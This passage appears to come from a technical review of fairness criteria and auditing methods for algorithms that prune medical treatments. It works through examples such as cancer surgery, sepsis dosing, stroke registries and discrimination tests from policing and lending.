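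If every group had the same mix of types, principal fairness would guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds. Imai and Jiang expect the mix to differ between groups in many applications, because discrimination affects people's circumstances and therefore their potential outcomes.

### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness uses a different hypothetical. It asks what the policy would have done if the same patient had belonged to another group. If D(a) is the decision the patient would get as a member of group a, the criterion requires

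P(D(a) = 1) = P(D(b) = 1)

for each patient, given that patient's history. Anything that depends on group membership changes too. In the admissions example in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), barriers in early schooling lower girls' exam scores. A female applicant must have the chance of admission she would have had as a man, with the score she would have had as a man. A pruning policy passes if no patient's chance of losing a treatment would change with their group.

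*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the criterion to policies that make a series of decisions. It uses data from PowerED, a trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning system gave each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counselor, based partly on the pain the patient reported. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain, so such a system could give them too few live calls even if it had no data on ethnicity.

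Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates what each patient's reports would have been in every other group. At the first step, it subtracts the average for the patient's own group and adds the average for the other group. It then carries the estimates forward from week to week, and the policy learns from the full set. In simulations, this made decisions depend much less on group membership but lowered the reward somewhat.

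The same adjustment can hurt people who need help. Coston and colleagues describe a girl who is likely to fail because parents or teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. She would have been at lower risk as a boy, so a counterfactually fair policy might deny her a tutor. Discrimination increased her actual need, whereas ethnicity affected what the opioid patients reported but not how much they needed counseling. Hospital records can contain both problems. Missing laboratory tests can hide a group's needs, while a group that received poor care in the past may really be sicker.

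Imai and Jiang raise the more basic objection that it is hard to say what changing a person's race would mean. They also show that counterfactual fairness and principal fairness can conflict. In their example, a rule with a cutoff of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other selects 36 percent of each type of person in both groups. This satisfies principal fairness, but changing a person's group would often change the decision. A single cutoff of 0.4 would satisfy counterfactual fairness but would select 84 percent of one group and 36 percent of the other.

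### Benefit fairness and the cancer-surgery example

Clinicians don't know which patients a treatment would save, but they can estimate how much it helps patients of a certain kind on average. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, build their criterion on this estimate. For patients with recorded characteristics x, the benefit is

Δ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x),

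which equals the share whom the treatment would help minus the share whom it would harm. Benefit fairness requires P(D = 1 | Δ = δ, A = a) to be the same in every group at every level of benefit δ. A pruning policy passes if patients who stand to gain equally from a treatment are equally likely to lose it.

In their main example, a clinical team can operate on half of its cancer patients. The team knows each patient's sex and the severity of the disease, w, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without surgery, the chance of surviving two years is 0.5 − w/5. Surgery raises it to 0.5 + 2w/15, so the benefit is w/3 for men and women alike. The team operates on everyone with a severity above 1/2. Men and women with the same benefit get the same decision, so benefit fairness holds.

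However, the men in the example are sicker than the women. The share of men with severity w or less is w², while for women it is 1 − (1 − w)². The team therefore operates on 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 of the men and (1/2)² = 1/4 of the women, so demographic parity fails by 50 percentage points.

Principal fairness fails as well. In this model surgery never harms anyone, so w/3 is also the share of patients at severity w whom surgery would save. Counting these patients means multiplying w/3 by the density of patients at each severity, which is 2w for men and 2(1 − w) for women. The shares of them above the cutoff are

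men: ∫₁⸝₂¹ (w/3)·2w dw ÷ ∫₀¹ (w/3)·2w dw = 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

women: ∫₁⸝₂¹ (w/3)·2(1 − w) dw ÷ ∫₀¹ (w/3)·2(1 − w) dw = 1/2.

Among patients whom surgery would save, men have a 7 in 8 chance of getting it and women have a 1 in 2 chance. The women tend to have milder disease, so more of them fall below the cutoff.

Among 720 men and 720 women, surgery could save 160 men and 80 women. The next table shows four ways to allocate 720 operations. Each gives surgery to the sickest patients of each sex first. Numbers are rounded.

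| Rule | Men operated on | Women operated on | Men saved | Women saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same severity cutoff for both sexes | 540 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Gap in surgery rates of 20 points | 432 | 288 | 120 | 56 | 175 |
| Equal chances for patients whom surgery would save | 413 | 307 | 116 | 58 | 173 |
| Equal surgery rates | 360 | 360 | 103 | 63 | 167 |

Plecko and Bareinboim defend the first rule by arguing that the team can act only on what it knows. A man and a woman at severity 0.6 each gain 20 percentage points from surgery, and nothing in the records gives a reason to prefer either. To save more women, the team would have to turn away men who stand to gain more. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that treating patients in order of benefit until capacity runs out gives the best average outcome and satisfies benefit fairness, which they therefore regard as a minimal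 requirement.

Under principal fairness, men and women whom surgery would save have the same claim to it, but half of those women don't get it, compared with an eighth of those men. The team's inability to identify these patients explains the gap but doesn't remove it. Equal surgery rates overcorrect, because 79 percent of these women and 65 percent of these men would then get surgery. The argument for equal rates has to rest on the value of equal access or on the injustice of whatever made the groups differ.

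Benefit fairness also depends on what data the hospital collects. If the team had no measure of severity, it would know only the average benefit for each sex, 2/9 for men and 1/9 for women, and treating patients in order of estimated benefit would give all 720 operations to men. Benefit fairness would still hold, because no man and woman would have the same estimated benefit. An auditor who uses this criterion therefore has to check how well the estimates distinguish patients within each group.

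### Unjust differences in benefit

Giving the same treatment to people who would benefit equally may not be enough if the difference in benefit between groups is itself unjust. Plecko and Bareinboim divide such a difference into three parts. A direct effect occurs when the treatment works differently for men and women who are otherwise alike. An indirect effect works through something that sex influences, such as severity at diagnosis. A spurious effect comes from a factor merely associated with sex, such as age. In the surgery example, the whole difference is indirect, because women have regular screening tests and doctors therefore find their cancers earlier.

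If the team considers this pathway unfair, causal benefit fairness tells it to calculate each woman's benefit as if her severity had followed the men's pattern. A woman at severity w takes the severity of the man with the same rank among men, so her adjusted benefit is

(1/3)·√(1 − (1 − w)²).

At severity 0.3, the actual benefit is 0.10 and the adjusted benefit is about 0.24. The team applies one cutoff to the men's actual benefits and the women's adjusted benefits. Plecko and Bareinboim give a cutoff of 1/4, which would select only 44 percent of each sex. A cutoff of about 0.236 would use the full capacity and select half of each sex, the same patients that equal surgery rates would select.

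They also describe a less drastic approach that uses actual benefits but limits the gap in surgery rates. With a limit of 20 percentage points, the benefit cutoffs are 0.21 for men and 0.12 for women, and the team operates on about 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women.

The screening example is a weak case for either adjustment. Women need the operation less because they are diagnosed earlier, which is an advantage. Full adjustment would save 23 more women and 37 fewer men. The case would be stronger for a group that gains little from surgery because poor access to care delayed diagnosis until the cancer was too advanced. Ranking those patients by benefit would disadvantage them again. The calculation can identify the pathway behind a difference, but someone still has to judge whether that pathway is unjust.

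*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds a similar conflict in policies that make repeated decisions. If groups differ in how often they are in states where treatment helps, a policy cannot both satisfy benefit fairness and eliminate its direct contribution to the gap between the groups.

Plecko and Bareinboim also tested their method on 50,827 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the database that Bovenzi and colleagues used. Staff put 10.6 percent of these patients on mechanical ventilation. Men were 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to be ventilated, and 1.6 points of this gap were a direct effect of sex. Women were less likely to be ventilated at every level of estimated benefit. Allocating the same number of ventilators by estimated benefit reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and removing the direct effect of sex on the benefit reduced it to 0.7. These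 results suggest biased allocation, but the outcome was blood oxygen over about three hours, not survival, and a model predicted the benefits.

### Equal gains and equal outcomes

All the criteria so far restrict decisions, and a pruning policy can satisfy nearly all of them and still help one group and harm another. Suppose every patient in the two hypothetical groups of 1,000 was due to receive the treatment, which would help 100 patients and harm 300 in group A, and help 300 and harm 100 in group B. It would make no difference to the other 600 in each group. An algorithm then withholds the treatment from a random 20 percent of each group.

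This produces the numbers in the earlier table, with 40 more good outcomes in group A and 40 fewer in group B. Yet a random choice is unrelated to anything about the patient, so demographic parity, counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and benefit fairness all hold. Equalized odds fails, but the failure is misleading. If half of the unaffected patients would do well, 27 percent of the patients with good outcomes in group A lost the treatment, compared with 14 percent in group B. An auditor might conclude that the algorithm had deprived group A, even though group A gained from it.

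Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, propose two criteria that apply to outcomes directly. Their equal benefit criterion compares a new policy with a baseline. If Y_new and Y_old are a patient's outcomes under the two policies, it requires

P(Y_new − Y_old ≤ z | A = a) to be the same in every group, for every value z.

This criterion comes closest to measuring downstream harm because it compares outcomes with those under a stated alternative. The random algorithm fails it when the baseline is care before pruning, because group A gains and group B loses. No one observes both outcomes for the same patient, so Gultchin and colleagues use upper and lower bounds.

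Equal benefit leaves existing gaps as they are. Gultchin and colleagues recommend it where those gaps are legitimate or where the policy can do little about them. One of their examples is an update to a health app that younger users will probably like more. The developer may only want to avoid widening the gap between age groups.

Their other criterion, moderation breaking, aims to reduce gaps. It splits the average outcome for group s, characteristics x and action a into three parts:

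f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x).

The first part differs between groups but doesn't depend on the action, so no treatment policy can change it. The last part depends on the action in the same way for every group. In the middle part, the effect of the action depends on the group, and the criterion requires the average of this part to be nearly equal across groups. A pruning policy passes if it leaves little of the outcome gap that a different choice of treatments could remove. Many different splits fit the same data, so the result depends partly on how the analyst fits the model.

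Bian and colleagues prove that, with two treatments, a policy can give two groups equal treatment rates and equal outcomes only if neither group does better than the other under both treatments. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group B does 10 percentage points better than group A with a drug and 5 points worse without it. If both groups get the drug with probability p, outcomes are equal when 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, so p must be 1/3. A hospital would have to give the drug to a random third of these patients, even if it helps all of them. If group B did worse both with and without the drug, no shared probability would make outcomes equal.

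### Recommendations and treatment taken up

Many algorithms only advise, so a clinician may give a treatment the algorithm has pruned, and a patient may decline one it recommends. Zhou (2024), in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, therefore distinguishes the recommendation R from the treatment taken, T. Parity in recommendations requires P(R = 1 | A) to be equal across groups A. Parity in take-up requires P(T = 1 | A) to be equal across groups, or to differ by no more than a chosen amount.

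In a hypothetical example, an algorithm recommends a treatment to half of the patients in each of two groups. Of the patients with a recommendation, 90 percent take the treatment in group A and 60 percent do in group B. Without a recommendation, 10 percent take it in either group. The share treated is then 50 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B. To equalize take-up at 50 percent, the algorithm would have to recommend the treatment to 80 percent of group B, compared with 50 percent of group A.

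Take-up often differs for reasons unrelated to need. Zhou cites research in which Black and Latinx patients switched away from their first contraceptive prescription more often than others, partly because of insurance coverage. In Los Angeles County in 2019, a third of all applications for SNAP, the US food assistance program, were denied because of a missed interview. Zhou also reanalyzed a study of text messages that reminded people to renew their SNAP benefits. The people with the most to gain from a reminder tended to be the most likely to respond. This link was weaker for nonwhite recipients, and targeting the people with the most to gain produced large gaps in access.

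An audit of pruning advice should therefore count how often each group receives a pruned treatment anyway. If clinicians override the algorithm more often for white patients, equal pruning rates will lead to unequal treatment. To predict take-up under a new policy, Zhou assumes that people will respond to recommendations as they did before. This assumption is safest for small changes to an existing system. Predicting outcomes also requires assuming that a recommendation affects patients only by changing whether they get the treatment.

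### Choosing a criterion

The choice of fairness criterion depends mainly on whether the action is a benefit or a burden, whether it is scarce, whether its effects differ, and whether access has value in itself.

| Situation | Suitable criterion | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment helps every group, and nothing else is relevant to the choice | Demographic parity in take-up | Careless selection within one group |
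| Access has value in itself, as with insurance coverage | Demographic parity in take-up | Ignoring real differences in need |
| The treatment is scarce, and some patients gain more than others | Benefit fairness | Poor estimates of benefit for some groups |
| The treatment is scarce, and past injustice has lowered a group's benefit | Causal benefit fairness, or a limit on the gap in rates | Fewer good outcomes overall |
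| The treatment helps some groups and harms others | Equal benefit over a baseline | Leaving existing gaps in place |
| The action is a burden, such as monitoring | Counterfactual equalized odds, among people who would do well without it | Ignoring how far the action helps the others |
| The records understate a group's needs | Counterfactual fairness | Denying help to people whose greater need is real |

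If a treatment is plentiful, a hospital doesn't have to rank patients and can offer it to everyone who is likely to benefit.

The fairness criteria for treatment decisions do not fit the pruning of patient records, because pruning affects only future patients. The equal benefit criterion still applies to those patients, with a policy trained on all the records as the baseline.

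## Limits of audits without outcomes, and the difficulty of measuring harm

Rate measures are much easier to use than outcome-based measures, but they miss several kinds of harm. Adding outcome data solves only part of the problem.

### Harms that equal pruning rates can hide

In the earlier example, pruning at equal rates helped group A and hurt group B. Equal rates can also hide unequal need. Suppose an algorithm keeps a scarce treatment for 300 of the 1,000 patients in each group and prunes it for the other 700. If 300 patients in group A and 600 in group B would die without it, the algorithm can treat everyone at risk in group A but at most half of those in group B. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that similar rates can mask this kind of inequity when the records don't capture need.

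Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the pruning rate. Suppose a treatment would harm 200 of the 1,000 patients in each group and help the other 800. In group A, the algorithm prunes the treatment for exactly the 200 patients it would harm. In group B, where the records are poorer, the algorithm prunes it for 100 patients it would harm and 100 it would help. The pruning rate is 20 percent in both groups, but in group B, 100 patients lose a treatment that would help them and another 100 receive it and are harmed.

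### The maternal-sepsis audit

Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, audited a sepsis-dosing model without estimating how its doses would affect patients. They asked whether the model was safe for patients who develop sepsis during pregnancy or childbirth, or after a birth or abortion. They rebuilt a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors every four hours. Its main reward is +15 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −15 otherwise, with smaller rewards based on lactate and the SOFA score.

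Carey and colleagues used records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, to compare 74 sepsis patients who had pregnancy-related diagnoses with 370 others of the same sex and similar age. The two groups were about equally sick on arrival, with average SOFA scores of 6.7 and 6.9, and about 30 percent of each died within 90 days.

Clinicians had given slightly more vasopressor to the comparison group. The model's suggestions differed less between the groups than the clinicians' decisions did. Carey and colleagues judged fairness partly by how similar the model's suggestions were for the two groups, because clinicians disagree about whether maternal sepsis needs different treatment and the usual presumption is that it does not. They wrote that the result implies the model is safe and fair for these patients, but that 74 patients are too few for a strong conclusion.

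Similar doses are fair only if patients in both groups need similar doses. If pregnant patients do better with less vasopressor, the model would overdose them and comparing doses would not reveal the problem. The comparison also can't show whether the clinicians' lower doses reflect useful caution or undertreatment. Carey and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that UK clinicians use vasopressors less in pregnancy, probably because they fear for the baby or because the ward can't give the drugs. The model's reward also omits the baby's outcome.

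Carey and colleagues looked for one possible cause of error, the model's reliance on measurements whose normal range is different in pregnancy. White blood cell counts, for example, are usually higher, so a model that relies on them might be wrong about how sick a pregnant patient is. The team trained the model ten times and ranked the measurements by their influence on its suggestions, but the rankings varied so much between runs that they judged the method not useful here.

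The death rates don't settle the question either, because they come from patients the clinicians treated, and nobody knows how many of the 74 would have died on the model's doses.

### Error rates among patients who would benefit

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the patients who would benefit from a treatment lose it to pruning. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, call these patients responders. They would have a bad outcome without the treatment and a good one with it. Anti-responders are the reverse, and non-responders have the same outcome either way. For group a, the share of responders who keep the treatment is

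P(D = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), A = a).

Kallus and Zhou call this the true positive rate. They start by assuming that treatment is ignorable, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment was unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A randomized trial guarantees this. Even under this favorable assumption, the true positive rate is not identified, because the data are compatible with more than one value, however many patients the trial includes.

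In a hypothetical trial, half of the patients have high lactate and half have low lactate, and the algorithm prunes the treatment for everyone with low lactate.

| | High lactate (treatment kept) | Low lactate (treatment pruned) |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes with treatment | 50% | 70% |
| Good outcomes without treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Average effect | +20 points | +10 points |

The average effect is the share of responders minus the share of anti-responders. Among patients with high lactate, the share of responders could be anywhere from 20 percent, with no anti-responders, to 50 percent, with 30 percent anti-responders. The share of anti-responders can't exceed 30 percent, because only 30 percent of these patients do well without the treatment. By the same reasoning, the share of responders among patients with low lactate can be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent.

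If the treatment harms nobody, the responders make up 20 percent of the patients with high lactate and 10 percent of those with low lactate. The algorithm then keeps the treatment for 20/(20 + 10), or 67 percent, of all responders. If the treatment harms as many patients with high lactate as possible and none with low lactate, that share is 50/(50 + 10), or 83 percent. If it harms as many patients with low lactate as possible and none with high lactate, the share is 20/(20 + 40), or 33 percent. The trial results are the same in all three cases.

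Kallus and Zhou then show that the true positive rate becomes identified if the treatment never harms anyone, an assumption called monotone treatment response. More generally, let τ be the average effect for patients with given characteristics and h the share of them whom the treatment would harm. The share of responders is τ + h, so the true positive rate in group a is

E[(τ + h)·D | A = a] / E[τ + h | A = a],

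where E means the average over patients. A trial can estimate τ but not h. If h is zero for everyone, the whole formula can be estimated. If an auditor is willing to assume only that h never exceeds some limit B, the formula gives a range. These are the ranges for the hypothetical trial:

| Assumed limit on the share harmed | Responders who keep the treatment | Largest possible gap between two groups with these trial results |
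|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 points |
| 5% | 57–71% | 14 points |
| 12% | 48–76% | 29 points |
| No limit | 33–83% | 50 points |

In the last column, two groups are assumed to have the same trial results and pruning rates. The share of people harmed can still differ between the groups, so these figures don't show whether responders lose the treatment more often in one group than in the other.

### The no-harm assumption and pruning

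Kallus and Zhou consider the no-harm assumption reasonable for programs that provide an extra benefit, such as job training. It fits pruning poorly, because pruning for safety presumes that some treatments harm some patients. If no treatment ever did harm, withholding one could save money but never improve a patient's outcome, so an auditor who makes this assumption rules out the algorithm's main benefit before measuring anything.

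The limit B therefore has to be large enough to include the harms that pruning is meant to prevent, but nobody knows how large that is. Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12 percent of treatments for terminally ill sepsis patients were harmful. That estimate doesn't translate directly into a value of B, but a limit of that size in the hypothetical trial already leaves a range of 29 points.

Kallus and Zhou's other error measure, the true negative rate, also suits pruning poorly. It is the share of all non-responders and anti-responders who don't get the treatment, so it counts withholding a useless treatment and withholding a lethal one as equally correct. An audit of pruning would need a separate figure for anti-responders, which is not identified either.

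Data can sometimes disprove the no-harm assumption but can never confirm it. If the average effect is negative among patients with certain recorded characteristics, the treatment must harm some of them. Kallus found such harm in a job-training trial that he and Zhou had earlier used as a case study, which randomly assigned unemployed people in France to standard benefits, a public counseling program or a private one. He compared results among people with different job histories and other characteristics, and showed that moving everyone from standard benefits to the public program would leave some people without a job who would otherwise have found one within six months. The overall results alone could not show that the program would harm anyone.

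Kallus and Zhou had compared the same two options, using about 7,950 participants. On average, the public program raised employment by 2.3 percentage points. They simulated policies offering it to the people with the largest predicted benefit, and allowed for different amounts of harm. Because few people were responders, the possible range of true positive rates was wide. The clearest gap was by age. Among people who would benefit, those over 26 were up to 10 percentage points less likely than younger people to get a place. Such gaps can arise even when a policy correctly ranks people by expected benefit, if the recorded characteristics predict benefit better in one group than in another.

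### Records from before a treatment existed

Byun and colleagues studied a narrower quantity that is easier to bound, the share of patients who get a treatment among those who would die without it. Records from before the treatment became available show what happens to untreated patients. If the risk of death without treatment stays the same afterwards, researchers can combine these records with later ones that show who was treated to bound this share.

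Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so the other 40 to 50 would have died without treatment. Doctors therefore treated between 44 and 56 percent of the 90 patients who would have died untreated, whatever unrecorded information they used.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a US database of more than 7 million people with confirmed infections. Death was so rare that, without further assumptions, the share of people at risk who received the drug could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

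They then limited how strongly doctors' decisions could depend on unrecorded risk. Their parameter γ compares patients with the same recorded characteristics who would and would not die untreated. A γ of 1.11 means that either group is at most 1.11 times as likely as the other to get the drug. Up to this value, among patients who would die untreated, Black patients received Paxlovid less often than white patients. For Black and Asian patients, the gap persisted up to a γ of 1.21.

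Byun and colleagues found that diabetes changed the chance of treatment by a factor of up to 1.09. They concluded that an unrecorded factor would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the gap. But 1.09 is close to 1.11, and several weaker factors could together exceed 1.11. The method would also fail if vaccination or a new variant had changed the risk of death between the two periods. It fits new treatments best, because an old treatment that an algorithm has started to prune may have no earlier period in which everyone went without it.

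### Off-policy evaluation and the stroke registry

Developers train most treatment policies on records of ordinary care, where treatment is not random. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Importance sampling uses the patients whose treatment matched the new policy's recommendations, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a model to predict the total reward under the new policy.

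Confounding can bias both methods. It occurs when something that influenced the choice of treatment also affected the outcome and the analysis doesn't fully account for it. Both methods also need overlap, meaning that similar patients received each of the treatments being compared.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested these methods on registry data from 44,894 stroke patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals from April 2018 onward. The policies chose among six options for preventing another stroke, including combinations of anti-clotting drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins, once during acute care and again at discharge. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, tried five families of algorithms and 14 versions of the reward.

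The standard reward relied mainly on the modified Rankin scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke. Another version added a penalty if the patient got worse in the first 72 hours, and with it the learned policy appeared clearly better than the doctors (p = 0.0002).

Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. If patients with mild strokes tend to get certain drugs, a policy that favors those drugs can look good because its recommendations resemble the care given to people who were going to recover anyway. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 characteristics, none of which described treatment. The predictions explained 70 percent of the variation in disability. Rhee subtracted them from the actual results, so that the reward was for doing better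 than expected, and adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Disability adjusted for prognosis, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability adjusted, penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
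| Disability and penalty both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

The gain was no longer statistically significant with both adjustments (p = 0.291), and the policy looked worse than the doctors with only one. Even the largest gain, +0.0101, was small. It equals about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, where one point is 0.167 in these units. In a separate analysis of disability after one year, an apparent gain of +0.0133 became −0.0004 after adjustment.

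By Rhee's estimate, the adjustment may also have removed up to 27 percent of any real benefit, which is too little to explain the whole decline. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from 15 training runs that shared many patients. The results show that the policy's apparent benefit depended on how the reward handled prognosis, but they don't prove that the policy had no benefit.

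The same flaw could create or hide a gap between demographic groups. Women aged 75 or over in the registry had an average disability of 2.64 after three months, compared with 1.18 for men under 65. The women had arrived with more severe strokes, so a comparison of raw outcomes would mix this difference in prognosis with any difference in the quality of treatment.

### Thin overlap

Importance sampling was unusable in the stroke registry. Its weights were so uneven that the 44,894 patients carried about as much information as 94 equally weighted ones. Analysts call this the effective sample size and calculate it as

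(∑w)² / ∑w²,

where w is each patient's weight. The largest weight was close to 10¹⁵, so a handful of patients could determine the result. A fairness audit would have had to divide the information from those 94 patients among several demographic groups.

Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses a model and so can produce an estimate even where the data are thin. This avoids extreme weights but makes the result depend on the model. Reading the policy's value directly from the algorithm that had learned it was worse still, giving estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee notes that the developers of the AI Clinician used a form of importance sampling and did not report a check with fitted Q-evaluation.

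Overlap was also poor for statins, which 90 percent of the patients received. Only 22 percent had a predicted chance of between 10 and 90 percent of getting one. For most of the others, almost everyone with similar characteristics got the drug, so the records contain little evidence about how these patients would have fared without it.

Rhee's sex and age analysis shows how this can affect a comparison of groups. It used one model to predict disability for patients who got statins and another for those who did not, then subtracted the predictions to estimate the effect of statins. A negative effect means less disability.

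| Group | Patients | Share given a statin | Estimated effect on disability (Rankin points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 11,882 | 92.0% | +0.023 |
| Men 65–74 | 7,511 | 91.6% | −0.066 |
| Men 75 and over | 7,824 | 89.5% | +0.009 |
| Women under 65 | 4,764 | 89.7% | +0.014 |
| Women 65–74 | 4,191 | 90.3% | −0.072 |
| Women 75 and over | 8,802 | 87.5% | +0.014 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that statins help people aged 65 to 74 and slightly harm everyone younger or older. Every estimate is statistically significant, but the tests only check whether the average of the model's predictions differs from zero and don't account for errors in the model itself. About 400 women aged 65 to 74 went without a statin, and the prediction for all 4,191 women in that age group depends heavily on them. Rhee attributes the odd age pattern to this lack of data and warns against reading it as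 a demographic disparity. The estimates also lack the adjustment for prognosis that eliminated the policy's overall gain.

Another reason for caution is that two of the paper's estimates of the benefit of statins are hard to reconcile. This analysis put the benefit across all patients at 0.006 Rankin points, but elsewhere in the paper the same type of model gives an unadjusted benefit of about 0.21 points for the same number of patients.

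Rhee concludes that the analysis found no evidence of algorithmic bias against any group. However, the analysis could hardly have detected such bias, because it estimated the effects of statins, not what the learned policy would recommend to each group or how those patients would fare.

Pruning can make the lack of overlap worse. Once a hospital follows an algorithm that rules out a treatment for certain patients, its new records will contain no outcomes from giving such patients that treatment. An auditor then has to rely on older records, on cases where clinicians overrode the algorithm, or on a trial that randomly assigns some of these patients to the treatment.

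### One threshold with different average harm

Even if an auditor knew how many patients each pruned treatment would have harmed, comparing averages could still give the wrong impression of the rule. Suppose a treatment has a 10 percent chance of helping any patient, and the algorithm uses the same rule in both groups, pruning the treatment whenever the risk of harm is above 10 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
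|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk of harm (treatment kept) | 800 | 800 |
| Patients above the threshold (treatment pruned) | 200, at 50% risk | 200, at 15% risk |
| Pruning rate | 20% | 20% |
| Pruned patients the treatment would have harmed | 100 | 30 |
| Pruned patients the treatment would have helped | 20 | 20 |
| Net result of pruning | 80 better off | 10 better off |

The treatment would have harmed half of the pruned patients in group A but only 15 percent of those in group B. The algorithm applies the same threshold to both groups, so this difference does not mean that it takes treatment away from group B on weaker evidence. The averages differ because patients in group A who exceed the threshold do so by much more.

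Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, and it has received the most attention in research on policing. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which police search every driver with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Searches succeed 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers, even though the police apply the same standard to both groups. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the same reasoning to medicine. If one group has more people at high risk of infection, its tests can come back positive more often even when doctors test everyone above the same level of risk.

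The figures in the table, 80 and 10, correctly measure how much each group gained from pruning, but they are misleading if the auditor wants to know whether the algorithm applied a stricter rule to one group.

Combining rates with outcomes doesn't always reveal the decision rule either. Simoiu and colleagues describe two situations in which police search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. In one situation, police search members of the first group when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30 percent, and members of the second when it is at least 35 percent, so they are stricter with the first group. In the other, the thresholds are 30 and 25 percent, so they are stricter with the second.

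Simoiu and colleagues separate such cases by estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk together, using differences between many police departments. In Raleigh, North Carolina, 16 percent of searches of Black drivers succeeded, compared with 13 percent for white drivers, which would normally suggest bias against white drivers. But the estimated thresholds were 6 percent for Black drivers and 9 percent for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers. A hospital version would need comparable data from many hospitals, and its results would depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions.

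### A test that combines rates and outcomes

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) presents a test that needs less data. In lending, the test indicates discrimination against a group if its members get loans less often and those who get them repay more often. Either fact alone can mislead, but Gaebler and Goel prove that the two together correctly indicate discrimination, provided that the share of people who belong to the group steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases.

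The proof relies on at least one of the two comparisons being right. Suppose the lender does not hold the group to a higher standard. If the group has better risks overall, its members will get loans at least as often as others. If it has worse risks, those who get loans will repay no more often than others. The group therefore cannot both get loans less often and repay them more often.

The condition fails when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other, as in the hypothetical case above. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing. In simulations based on those data, the test was sometimes inconclusive but almost never wrong. They also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32,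 and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

The test could be adapted to pruning by comparing outcomes among patients who keep a treatment. Suppose an algorithm keeps 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B on a blood thinner, and 4 percent of the treated patients in group A have serious bleeding compared with 2 percent in group B. Group B's lower rates of both treatment and bleeding suggest that its patients must have a lower risk of bleeding than group A's to keep the drug. Even a single cutoff for both groups could have this effect if the risk score overstates the danger for group B.

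This version avoids the problem of unseen outcomes because it uses only treated patients' outcomes. It requires hospitals to record bleeding equally well in both groups, and it tests only whether the algorithm is stricter about bleeding, not whether patients are better off overall. As Gaebler and Goel state it, the test also requires both rates to differ between the groups, so it is inconclusive when an audit finds equal pruning rates.

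### Uses of a rate audit

A rate audit can detect unequal access long before outcomes are available. In the Korean stroke registry, the one-year results extracted in March 2026 covered 72 percent of the eligible patients admitted in 2024 and less than 5 percent of those admitted in 2025. An auditor could have compared the prescriptions of all these patients as soon as they left the hospital.

Pruning rates are most informative when trials have shown that a treatment helps every group by a similar amount. Suppose a drug saves 5 of every 100 patients who take it. If an algorithm prunes the drug for 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the pruning causes about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients in the first group and 10 in the second. This calculation assumes that the patients who lose the drug would have benefited as much as the average patient. An algorithm designed to find poor candidates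 should instead select patients who would have benefited less. An auditor can check the assumption on a sample of cases instead of following up everyone.

Pruning rates are also useful for finding faults. If one group's rate doubles after a software update while the patients stay much the same, the hospital can investigate within days. The cause might be a missing laboratory feed or a changed unit of measurement, and staff could correct it before there are enough outcomes to measure the harm.

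## Simulations and a survey: what happens when rates are made equal

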